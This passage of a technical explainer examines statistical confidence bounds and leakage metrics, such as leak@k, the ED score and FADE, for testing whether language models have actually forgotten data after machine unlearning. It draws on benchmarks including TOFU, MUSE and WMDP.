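The gambler chooses $\lambda$ before seeing the score. If $m$ is the true mean, the expected factor is 1, so the game is fair. As before, the evaluator discards $m$ once the money has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$, and the largest remaining $m$ is the upper bound.

The margins below are what each method adds to the sample mean for 1,024 answers at an alpha of 0.01. The betting column assumes the best constant $\lambda$, which a gambler would know only in hindsight, so real margins are somewhat larger:

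| Scores | Hoeffding | Anderson, clipped | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 896 at 0, 128 at 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Half at 0.4, half at 0.6 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.047 |

Betting does at least as well as the others in every row. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the betting framework that use particular, often poor, bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the bets to the scores seen so far and have released code. Their bounds can depend on the order of the answers. They also lack a simple formula, so Hoeffding's bound is easier to use for planning a sample size.

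If the scorer gives only 0 or 1, the mean is the failure probability, and Clopper–Pearson beats all four methods in the last row with a margin of 0.037.

Part of the empirical Bernstein margin is avoidable. Maurer and Pontil split alpha evenly between the mean and the variance, which makes the interval about 11% longer in large samples at an alpha of 0.05, according to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024). Small samples are a bigger problem. With 30 answers and an alpha of 0.01, the last term alone is 0.43, while Hoeffding's whole margin is 0.28, so the empirical Bernstein bound is a poor choice for an evaluator who can afford only 30 runs of an agent.

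*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) offers a better bound for such cases. It is never looser than Anderson's and becomes the Clopper–Pearson bound when the only possible scores are 0 and 1. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that solving a certain optimisation problem matches or improves any valid bound, including Hoeffding's. The exact problem is hard to solve, and the paper's computable approximation only sometimes improves the bound.

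Some popular methods give narrower intervals but no guarantee. Student's t and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, both put the upper limit at zero when every sampled answer scores 0. Gaffke found a much tighter bound than Anderson's. Learned-Miller and Thomas later proposed the same bound, but they only conjecture that it is valid. Phan and Learned-Miller still described its validity as unproven in July 2026.

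### The standard-deviation bound

Scholten and colleagues bound the standard deviation in five steps, adapting a method from *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022):

1. Use the two-sided DKW band to compute a lower limit $\underline\mu$ and an upper limit $\overline\mu$ on the mean.
2. For each piece from $\tau_i$ to $\tau_{i+1}$, find the largest squared distance $\eta_i$ between a score in the piece and a possible mean. It is enough to check the two ends of the piece against the two limits.
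3. Pretend that every answer in the piece is that far from the mean. The variance is then at most the sum of each $\eta_i$ times the probability of its piece, $F(\tau_{i+1}) - F(\tau_i)$.
4. Rearrange the sum so that each $F(\tau_i)$ appears once, with the coefficient $c_i = \eta_{i-1} - \eta_i$.
5. Replace each unknown $F(\tau_i)$ with $F_n(\tau_i) + \epsilon$ if $c_i$ is positive and with $F_n(\tau_i) - \epsilon$ if it is negative, since these choices make the sum as large as the band allows.

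The bound $M_\sigma$ is the square root of the result. Every step uses the same band, so alpha does not need to be split further.

The printed formula uses a function called "sign" to select the upper or lower edge of the band. In an implementation, this function should be an indicator, equal to 1 if the coefficient is positive and 0 otherwise. The usual sign function gives −1 for negative coefficients, which turns $F_n - \epsilon$ into $F_n - 3\epsilon$. The bound would still be valid, but looser than necessary.

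The other detail can make the bound wrong. The printed formula subtracts $\eta_0$ times the lower limit on $F(0)$, the probability of a score of exactly 0, which removes answers that score 0 from the variance. If half of 1,024 answers score 0 and half score 1, a distribution with that split has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the printed bound is about 0.44. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* does not include this term, and removing it restores the guarantee. The bound then rises to 0.58, which is correct but uninformative, because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

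Maurer and Pontil prove a simpler alternative. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true standard deviation is at most

$$\sqrt{V_n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n-1}}$$

For 1,024 answers, this adds 0.095 to the sample standard deviation. If all the answers score 0, the limit is 0.095, while the corrected $M_\sigma$ is about 0.24.

### The ED score

While a model is still in training, developers may want one number that they can compute quickly and compare between versions. For this purpose, Scholten and colleagues propose the expectation-deviation score, or ED score:

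$$S_{\text{ED}} = \text{sample mean} + \rho \cdot \text{sample standard deviation}$$

They set $\rho$ to 2 in their unlearning experiments and suggest adjusting it to the risk of the application. The score has no margin for sampling error, so it guarantees nothing about the model. It also says little about the tail, as two invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0 in half the answers, 0.2 in the rest | 1 in one answer out of 82, 0.089 in the rest |
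| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ED score | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a score above 0.5 | 0 | 1.2% |

Model A never reveals more than a fifth of the secret, while model B reveals all of it in about 1.2% of answers. Changing $\rho$ can't separate them, because their scores have the same mean and standard deviation, but a Clopper–Pearson bound at a threshold of 0.5 can. After 1,024 answers, this bound would be 0.45% for model A and about 2.2% for model B if 12 of B's answers leaked. $M_{\text{gen}}$ would give 4.7% and 5.9%, a much smaller relative difference.

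The ED score is even more misleading with small samples. Model B has a 54% chance of not leaking the secret in any of 50 answers. Every answer would then score 0.089 and the sample standard deviation would be zero, so B's ED score would be 0.089, less than a third of what model A typically gets. A developer comparing these scores would pick B, the model that leaks.

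## Testing what an unlearned model still reveals

Scholten and colleagues developed these bounds with machine unlearning as their main case. Researchers test unlearning by asking the model questions it could answer before unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes a software framework for such tests and compares eight unlearning methods on ten metrics. Its three benchmarks are TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

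TOFU has 4,000 question–answer pairs about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn these facts only if researchers train it on them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. In the 90/10 split, the forget set covers 20 authors, or 400 questions.

MUSE-News uses real BBC articles published after August 2023. *Leak@k* uses 100 questions about the articles in the forget set, each answerable in a few words. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Scholten and colleagues also used questions, each paired with a keyword, to test a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

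### How the methods lower a probability

Most unlearning methods lower the probability of the answers in the forget set while training the model to keep its answers on the retain set. Gradient ascent does only the first, by training the model to increase its loss on the forget set. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits how hard the training pushes. Let $r$ be the probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises

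$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

Differentiating this with respect to the logarithm of the answer's probability gives the strength of the push, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as $r$ falls. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the value in *Leak@k*, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength once the answer is 100 times less likely. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which can damage the model's other abilities. NPO is gentler, but it may leave the answer some probability, so that sampling can still produce it.

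SimNPO drops the comparison with the earlier model and adjusts for answer length. BLUR-NPO nests the goals of forgetting and retaining instead of adding them together. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the forget set in a random direction. LoUK is designed to change few of the model's parameters.

A fixed forget set also contains only one wording of each answer. *Leak@k* points out that a model trained against that wording can still produce paraphrases of it.

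### Four requirements for a test

Scholten and colleagues set four requirements for an evaluation of unlearning:

1. It must quantify the extent of unlearning.
2. It must be efficient enough to use in practice.
3. It must reflect the risk of leaks in real use, including sampling, and detect information that remains in the model.
4. It must give guarantees about the risk of leaks.

They argue that existing greedy metrics meet only the first two. Their bounds address the last two, but the third is very hard to meet. Sampling answers to a fixed question can't detect knowledge that the model reveals only when the question is reworded, so Cheng, Huang and Wang sample rewordings as well as answers in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*.

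The second and fourth requirements also conflict, because tighter guarantees need more samples. For small models, the extra sampling takes a modest amount of time. *Leak@k* reports that a model with one billion parameters took 10 minutes to generate 200 answers to each of the 400 TOFU questions, and that scoring them took another 30 minutes. At the same speed, generating and scoring 1,024 answers per question would take about three and a half hours.

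### Harry Potter comes back

For the Harry Potter questions, Scholten and colleagues used their usual settings (1,024 answers per question, a top-p of 0.9 and an alpha of 0.01) and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books. With sampling, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the leakage probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

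With 1,024 answers, the upper bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 of them (8%) leak the keyword, so the high bound here isn't merely the result of a small sample. The same count would give a 99% lower bound of about 6%. If the leakage probability is 8%, a user who asks ten times has a 57% chance of getting the keyword at least once.

### Equal greedy scores on TOFU

On TOFU, Scholten and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small language model, and scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. For one question, they plotted the scores of 1,024 answers from two pairs of models. The models trained with gradient ascent and preference optimisation had the same greedy score, so a greedy test could not have told them apart, but their distributions were clearly different. The same was true of NPO and the researchers' own version of it, which adds training that makes the answers less varied.

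The plots cover only one question, but Scholten and colleagues also report figures for the 90/10 split as a whole:

| | RMU | GradDiff | Gradient ascent | NPO | NPO, less varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ROUGE-L | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Mean of sampled answers | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ED score | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

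For every method except RMU, the mean sampled score is within 0.01 of the greedy score. RMU's greedy answers overlap more with the reference than its sampled answers do, so greedy decoding makes RMU look worse than it is on average. For the other methods, sampling adds only the standard deviation.

Scholten and colleagues interpret the standard deviations of GradDiff and gradient ascent as substantial leakage, but the table alone doesn't establish this. If the reference sentence has 20 words, one extra matching word raises the recall form of ROUGE-L by 0.05, so harmless differences in wording could produce the same figure. Rare, complete leaks could too. If a question has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.05, up to 1% of answers could score 0.82 or more under Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean.

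For one question, the estimated mean and standard deviation settled quickly as the number of samples increased from 64 to 65,536, but the guarantees needed more samples to become tight. The margin that the formula adds to the mean is 0.20 with 64 samples, 0.05 with 1,024 and 0.006 with 65,536.

An average can also stay the same while the individual questions change a great deal. *Leak@k* shows this on TOFU with an entailment model as the scorer. The overall figures match those for NPO, which leaked on 19% of the questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of its sampled answers. The questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers, while the questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. The two changes nearly cancel:

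$$0.81 \times 0.107 + 0.19 \times 0.624 = 0.205$$

About 42% of the leaks therefore came from questions that the model had passed in the greedy test.

### The most revealing of k answers

A mean describes what one answer reveals, but a user can ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. *Leak@k*, which its authors presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a metric for this situation. For $k$ independent answers with scores $X_1, \dots, X_k$,

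$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} X_j\Big]$$

This is the expected score of the most revealing answer. If the scorer gives only 0 or 1, the expected score equals $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance of at least one leak, which is also the formula for pass@k.

The simplest way to estimate leak@k is to draw $k$ answers and record the highest score. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. But it is very noisy, because with a yes-or-no scorer it can only be 0 or 1.

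A better estimate uses $n > k$ answers. Any $k$ of them, chosen without regard to their scores, are independent draws from the output distribution, so their highest score is an unbiased estimate. Averaging this score over every choice of $k$ answers keeps the estimate unbiased and removes the randomness from picking a single group.

The average has a simple formula. Sort the scores from the lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to the highest, $x_{(n)}$. The score in position $j$ is the highest in its group if the other $k-1$ members come from the $j-1$ positions below it. This happens in $\binom{j-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, so

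$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(j)}$$

For example, if the scores are 0, 0.2 and 1 and $k$ is 2, the three possible pairs have maximum scores of 0.2, 1 and 1, and the estimate is their average, 0.73. *Leak@k* derives an equivalent formula by integrating over all thresholds.

With a yes-or-no scorer, this is the same as the standard pass@k estimate: one minus the share of groups that contain no leak.

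Take 200 answers with 2 leaks, and let $k$ be 64. The first leak is outside a random group of 64 with probability 136/200, and the second is then outside it with probability 135/199. The estimate is therefore

$$1-\frac{136}{200}\times\frac{135}{199} \approx 54\%$$

Putting the observed rate of 1% into $1-(1-p)^{64}$ gives 47% instead. This plug-in method is too low on average, because overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. If a model's true leakage probability is 1%, its leak@64 is 47%, but the plug-in estimate from 200 answers averages 42%.

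The unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one test. For this model, a test of 200 answers finds no leaks 13% of the time, in which case the estimate is 0%. With one leak the estimate is 32%, and with three it is 69%.

### What standard methods leak on TOFU

*Leak@k* applied the metric to Llama-3.2-1B with 200 answers per question. These are the average scores over the 400 forget-set questions at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1.0. The last column gives the average score on the retain set, where higher is better:

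| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.377 |

GradDiff barely changed the model. LoUK looks successful if each user asks once, since only about one answer in 20 leaks. But 128 attempts reveal the answer to 60% of the questions on average. Some of these correct answers must be guesses, because even a retrained model that never saw the forget set scores 0.622 at $k$ = 128.

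The scores also depend heavily on the scorer's false-alarm rate. If the entailment model wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a leak@128 of 47%. The real rate seems to be much lower, since the scorer flagged only about 0.1% of answers from the paper's best model, which was trained with its new method, RULE. Evenly spread false alarms at that rate would account for at most 12 percentage points of leak@128. But other models word their answers differently, so their false-alarm rates may be higher.

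### Do the rankings hold?

*Leak@k* states that the unlearning methods keep their ranking in almost all cases as temperature, top-p and $k$ change, and that this ranking matches the one under greedy decoding. If so, developers could choose a method with a greedy test, which takes little compute, and sample only to measure how much that method leaks.

The claim holds well for average leakage. On TOFU, the order from least to most leakage is BLUR-NPO, NPO, NPO+ENT (the variant that makes answers less varied), SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU, both under greedy decoding and when averaged over sampled answers.

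The two methods in the table that leak least, LoUK and BLUR-NPO, change order as $k$ grows. At $k$ = 1, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO, 0.049 against 0.109. It is still slightly ahead at $k$ = 64, but at $k$ = 128 it leaks more, 0.602 against 0.552. This reversal probably isn't sampling noise. The paper reports 25 repetitions of the whole test for one model, apparently GradDiff judging by the averages, and the results at $k$ = 128 had a standard deviation of 0.0066. LoUK's figures may be noisier because its leaks are rarer, but the gap of 0.05 is more than seven times that standard deviation.

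The two methods seem to remove knowledge in different ways. If LoUK leaked in 4.9% of its answers to every question, its leak@128 would be 99.8%, so its leaks must be concentrated on some of the questions. BLUR-NPO leaks more often overall but on fewer questions after 128 attempts, so its leaks must be even more concentrated. LoUK is the better choice if each user asks once, and BLUR-NPO is better if an attacker can ask more than a hundred times.

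The paper also summarises each method's growth in leakage with one number, $\gamma$, by fitting the curve

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where $L_k$ is the estimated leak@k. A smaller $\gamma$ means that leakage grows more slowly. The fitted values are 0.135 for BLUR-NPO and 0.141 for LoUK, which suggests that the two methods behave almost identically. But LoUK's curve doesn't have this shape. The formula gives it 0.36 at $k$ = 16, where the estimate is 0.29, and 0.52 at $k$ = 128, where the estimate is 0.60. Using the curve to predict leakage after 1,000 attempts would probably make LoUK look safer than it is.

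A method's rank also depends on which other metrics the ranking includes. *OpenUnlearning* ranks SimNPO first in a comparison that combines several metrics, though it notes limitations of its ranking procedure. In *Leak@k*, SimNPO leaks more than NPO on TOFU under both greedy decoding and sampling.

### News articles and hazardous knowledge

For MUSE-News, *Leak@k* used Llama-2-7B and scored answers by ROUGE-L recall. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1.0, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored between 0.22 and 0.29 at $k$ = 1. At $k$ = 128 they scored between 0.93 and 0.95, close to the model's score of 0.97 before unlearning. BLUR-NPO rose from 0.12 to 0.79. The four methods rank in the same order at both values of $k$, but with only 100 questions, the difference between 0.93 and 0.95 is weak evidence for ranking one method above another.

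The MUSE figures for BLUR-NPO are also inconsistent. The higher of two scores can't be greater than their sum, so leak@2 can't be more than twice leak@1, but the paper reports 0.12 at $k$ = 1 and 0.28 at $k$ = 2. The difference is too large to come from rounding, so the averaging formula can't have produced both values from the same set of answers. The figures may come from separate, smaller batches. If so, they are noisier than the TOFU results, which pass this check. The steep rise with $k$ is still far too large to be noise.

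One MUSE question shows how an unlearned model can leak an answer it is unlikely to start. The question asks for the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. The paper analyses 500 sampled answers from an unlearned model. Averaged over just two answers that leaked the price, the probability of the correct first digit after the pound sign was 18%, but the probability of the correct next token rose to 86% towards the end of the price. If those were the only leaks among the 500, the estimated leak@128 for this question would be 45%.

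The WMDP results, which cover RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B, are harder to interpret. RMU's multiple-choice score rose with $k$ under high-randomness settings, but random guessing among four options also produces at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model remembers anything.

NPO stayed at 26% for every $k$ and every decoding setting, which is close to chance for a single guess. The paper attributes this to excessive forgetting. When the researchers added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, NPO chose it 94% of the time, compared with 63% for RMU and 12% for the original model. Without answer options, NPO often produced gibberish and had a leak score of zero, so a developer who looked only at that score would prefer a model that had lost the ability to answer.

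Free-form answers give better evidence about RMU because a model can't get them right by choosing among four options. With a language model as the judge, RMU showed almost no leakage when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but clear leakage that grew with $k$ when both were 1.0.

### Why top-p matters more than temperature

*Leak@k* found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did on all three benchmarks, as in the earlier TOFU comparison of top-p values of 0.2 and 1.0. On MUSE-News, raising either setting increased leakage.

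For example, a model might give the safe token a probability of 0.7 and the token that begins the secret 0.3. At a top-p of 0.2, only the safe token remains, so the model never leaks at any temperature up to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 with top-p at 1.0 only reduces the secret token's probability to 1.4%, which still gives an 84% chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts.

The comparison between top-p and temperature depends on the settings tested. A top-p of 0.2 makes sampling nearly greedy, so finding that it prevents leaks doesn't show that lowering top-p from 1.0 to 0.9 would matter more than changing the temperature.

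Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed across the settings, so a company that runs its own model could reduce leaks by lowering top-p. This would make all the model's answers less varied, including those unrelated to the forget set. Lowering top-p also offers no protection once other people can download the model and choose their own settings.

### Attaching a guarantee to leak@k

The leak@k estimate has no guarantee, and it is least reliable when it shows the least leakage. If none of 200 answers to a question leaks, the estimated leak@128 is 0. But a model that leaks in each answer with a probability of 1% has a true leak@128 of 72%, and it will still produce 200 answers without a leak 13% of the time.

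For a yes-or-no scorer, a bound is easy to add. The chance of a leak in $k$ attempts rises with the leakage probability $p$, so an upper limit $U$ on $p$ gives an upper limit on leak@k with the same confidence:

$$\text{leak@}k \le 1-(1-U)^k$$

Scholten and colleagues have published code for their confidence bounds, so evaluators need to do only the last step themselves. The criticism in *Leak@k* that their evaluation ignores repeated attempts applies to the mean and the ED score, but not to a bound on $p$, which covers any number of independent attempts.

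When no answer leaks, $U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$ and the limit simplifies to $1-\alpha^{k/n}$. At 99% confidence, clean tests of different sizes give these limits:

| Clean answers | Upper limit on leakage probability | Upper limit on leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 0.45% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 5.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0046% | 0.59% |

A test that finds no leaks in 200 answers is therefore compatible with a 95% chance of at least one leak in the next 128 attempts. In the earlier example with 2 leaks in 200 answers, the estimated leak@64 was 54%. Its 99% upper limit is 93%, and a separate 99% lower limit is about 5%.

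Graded scores are harder to bound. The DKW inequality gives a valid upper limit on leak@k, but the calculation raises the DKW bound to the power of $k$, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. With 1,024 answers that all score 0, the upper limit on leak@128 is still 0.998. A better method is to choose a score threshold in advance, count the answers above it, and use that count to bound the chance that any of $k$ answers exceeds it.

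Average leak@k over a whole benchmark is much easier to bound than leak@k for a single question. Each question's estimate is unbiased and lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average if the samples for different questions are independent. For 400 questions and an alpha of 0.01, the inequality adds a margin of 0.076 to the estimated average. The upper limits on average leak@128 are then 0.68 for LoUK and 0.63 for BLUR-NPO, each at 99% confidence when taken separately. These limits apply only to what the entailment model flags on these 400 questions.

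If no answer to any question leaks, pooling the answers again gives a tighter limit. With 80,000 clean answers, the 99% upper limit on the average leakage probability is 0.0058%. For a given average leakage probability, the average leak@k is highest when all questions are equally likely to leak, so the average leak@128 is at most 0.73%. But a single question could account for the whole average, and its leak@128 could then be as high as 95%.

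## Telling remembered answers from guesses

A model can answer a forget-set question correctly without remembering anything. *Leak@k* includes a retrained model that learned about TOFU's other 180 authors but never saw the 20 in the forget set. The entailment scorer still counted many of its answers as leaks. Under the same settings as the unlearned models, the retrained model scored 0.169 on average for a single answer and 0.622 for the most revealing of 128. Both figures are more than half of what the original model scored before unlearning, so more than half of the original model's apparent leakage would remain even if the developer had never trained on the forget set.

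### Where the correct answers come from

The simplest explanation is luck, since even a guess with a probability of 1% will probably come up within 128 attempts. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show what this guessing looks like. They trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the retain set alone, with different random seeds, and asked for the profession of a forgotten author's father. These are some of the guesses, with their log-likelihoods converted to probabilities:

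| Guess | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| Massage therapist | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Photographer | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The copies tend to give similar answers, but the probability of a particular guess can differ more than a hundredfold between them, so one retrained model is a noisy standard for comparison on a single question. An average over 400 questions should be less noisy.

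A model can also infer answers from information it still has. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 invented each author's name to suit a birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a question that gives the birthplace and date narrows down the name. On MUSE-News, the retrained model in *Leak@k* produced several supposedly deleted facts, including the new number, 669, of a Polish bus route. The question gives the old number, 666, which makes 669 easier to guess. But 669 came up within 64 answers at a temperature of 0.2. At that temperature, a token that was 10 times less likely than the top token becomes 100,000 times less likely. The model must therefore have given 669 a fairly high probability, perhaps because an article in the retain set mentions it.

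The remaining possibility is scorer error. Some TOFU answers are so vague that a model never trained on them could match them, such as one saying that an author continues to experiment and push boundaries. The retrained model also leaked on 8.3% of questions under greedy decoding but in 16.8% of sampled answers. If its probabilities were well calibrated, its greedy answers should be right at least as often as its sampled ones. Either its greedy answers are wrong unusually often, or the scorer flags more harmless answers as leaks when the wording varies. A second scorer, GPT-4o-mini, gave similar results across the methods, which makes large scorer errors less likely, but both scorers may accept vague answers too readily.

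Further tests could separate these explanations. To measure luck, evaluators could score the same answers against false references of the same kind, such as a wrong profession. If the retrained model "leaks" the false profession as often as the true one, it is guessing. Evaluators could also test the model before it has learned about any TOFU author. Correct answers at that stage come from the question or from general knowledge, and those that appear only after training on the retain set probably come from patterns in the retained data. To find scorer errors, people would have to read a random sample of the flagged answers.

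### An absolute limit or a match with the retrained model

A developer can aim for a low leakage probability or for behaviour close to the retrained model's, and these goals can conflict. For a password, the goal should be a low leakage probability. A model that never saw a random four-digit code would guess it once in 10,000 answers, and a random 12-character password practically never. Any measurable leakage of such a password therefore comes from memory, so an absolute bound is enough, without retraining a model for comparison.

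For a common fact, closeness to a retrained model is a better goal than zero leakage. If someone asks a company to delete a news article that mentions the capital of France, a model retrained without the article will still name Paris. Forcing the leakage probability to zero would remove knowledge the company is entitled to keep.

Sometimes there is no retrained model to aim for. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that facts or capabilities may come from unknown training records. For example, a developer who wants to remove hazardous biological knowledge may not know which documents to leave out, and can then pursue only the absolute goal.

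The methods in *Leak@k* differ from the retrained model in both directions. The table gives each method's average leakage on TOFU minus the retrained model's:

| Method | One answer | Most revealing of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | +0.092 | +0.213 |
| NPO | +0.037 | +0.123 |
| BLUR-NPO | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| LoUK | −0.120 | −0.020 |
| RULE | −0.168 | −0.581 |

By the absolute standard RULE is the best of the five, but at 128 answers it is also the furthest from the retrained model.

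### Bounding the difference between two models

These differences also need margins for sampling error. For one question and a yes-or-no scorer, let $p_u$ and $p_r$ be the leakage probabilities of the unlearned and retrained models. The evaluator samples both, computes an upper Clopper–Pearson limit $U_u$ for the first and a lower limit $L_r$ for the second, and gives each half of alpha. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

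$$p_u - p_r \le U_u - L_r$$

Swapping the roles of the two models gives a lower limit on the difference. Suppose the unlearned model leaks in 30 of 1,024 answers and the retrained model in none. With 99% confidence, the unlearned model's leakage probability is at least 1.2 percentage points higher than the retrained model's. If neither model leaks in any of its sampled answers, the difference is at most 0.52 points.

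For averages over the benchmark, Hoeffding's inequality applies to both sets of answers together. With 200 answers from each model to each of the 400 questions, the one-sided 99% margin is 0.008 for a single answer and 0.107 for the most revealing of 128. NPO leaks more than the retrained model by more than the margin in both columns. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the retrained model in single answers, but at 128 answers the test can't distinguish either from it. Each comparison has 99% confidence on its own, and all of them refer to one retrained model.

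Showing that two models are close takes far more data than showing that they differ. Even if the observed leakage rates were identical, an evaluator would need about 53,000 answers from each model to show by the same inequality that the two leakage probabilities are within one percentage point of each other.

### What too little leakage gives away

If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 99% of the time, a user can learn the right answer by reversing it. Avoiding the right answer can also reveal it when there are more options. Suppose models with no information about an author name a certain genre in 10% of their answers about that author. The chance that 100 such answers all omit the genre is about 0.003%, so its absence suggests that someone has trained the model to avoid it. A random password can't be revealed this way, because nobody would notice that one string among trillions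 was missing.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that detects questions about the forget set and then shifts the model's internal activations. The paper tests whether an attacker can recognise training examples by how well the model predicts them. It measures the chance that the model predicts a random forget-set example better than a random unseen one, where 50% means the attacker learns nothing. Unlearning lowered this chance from about 100% to about 25%, because the model now tended to predict the forgotten examples worse than unseen ones. An attacker who knew about the method could reverse the rule and be right about 75% of the time.

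Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, point out that visible signs of unlearning reveal that a model once learned the data and that somebody asked for its removal. This could itself harm a patient who had a medical record deleted, though it hardly matters when the removed text is Harry Potter.

### Forget quality and what a high p-value means

Two models with equal leakage can still behave very differently, so researchers also compare other aspects of their outputs. TOFU's own measure, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each question $q$. This divides the average probability of five false answers $\hat a$ by the probability of a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct one, after adjusting for the number of tokens in each:

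$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A model that remembers the answer usually has a ratio well below 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's by finding the largest gap between their empirical distribution functions. Its p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues take a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting.

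But a high p-value can also mean that the test had too few questions. TOFU's forget sets range from 40 to 400 questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions, which looks like success, but about two in ten million with 400. The test also pools the questions, so it would miss a model that remembered the answers to some questions and not others, as long as the overall distribution of ratios matched.

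An upper bound on the gap would be more informative than a p-value, because a high p-value doesn't show that the gap is zero. If the questions are independent draws from a larger population, applying the DKW inequality to each set of 400 ratios shows with 99% confidence that the true gap is at most 0.17 larger than the observed gap, though this is a wide margin.

Cho and colleagues found that the choice of reference answers matters too. They used gradient ascent to unlearn TOFU's smallest forget set, and forget quality, given as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, rose from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. Strictly, the test was right, because a p-value of about one in 100,000 still firmly rejects equality. The mistake is to treat the rise as progress. When the researchers used the original answers instead of paraphrases, the score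 was much worse. (They give it as −31.05, which is lower than this test can produce with two sets of 40 ratios, so only the direction is reliable.)

With enough data, tests of equality can have the opposite problem and fail a successfully unlearned model because of harmless variation, as Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) argue in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*. They propose testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This is fairer, but it is a weak standard. If the original leaks a secret in 90% of answers and the retrained model never does, an unlearned model that leaks it in 40% still has a leakage rate closer to the retrained model's.

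### FADE compares the samples themselves

To avoid fixed reference answers, Cho and colleagues propose FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). It samples answers from both models and measures how probable each model finds the other's answers:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_u(y\mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_u}\left[\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right]$$

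Here $\pi_r$ and $\pi_u$ are the output distributions of the retrained and unlearned models. The first term is large if the unlearned model assigns low probability to the retrained model's guesses, and the second is large if the unlearned model produces answers that the retrained model wouldn't give. FADE is zero only when the distributions are identical. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question without top-p or top-k, and used the FADE between retrained models with different seeds as a realistic target.

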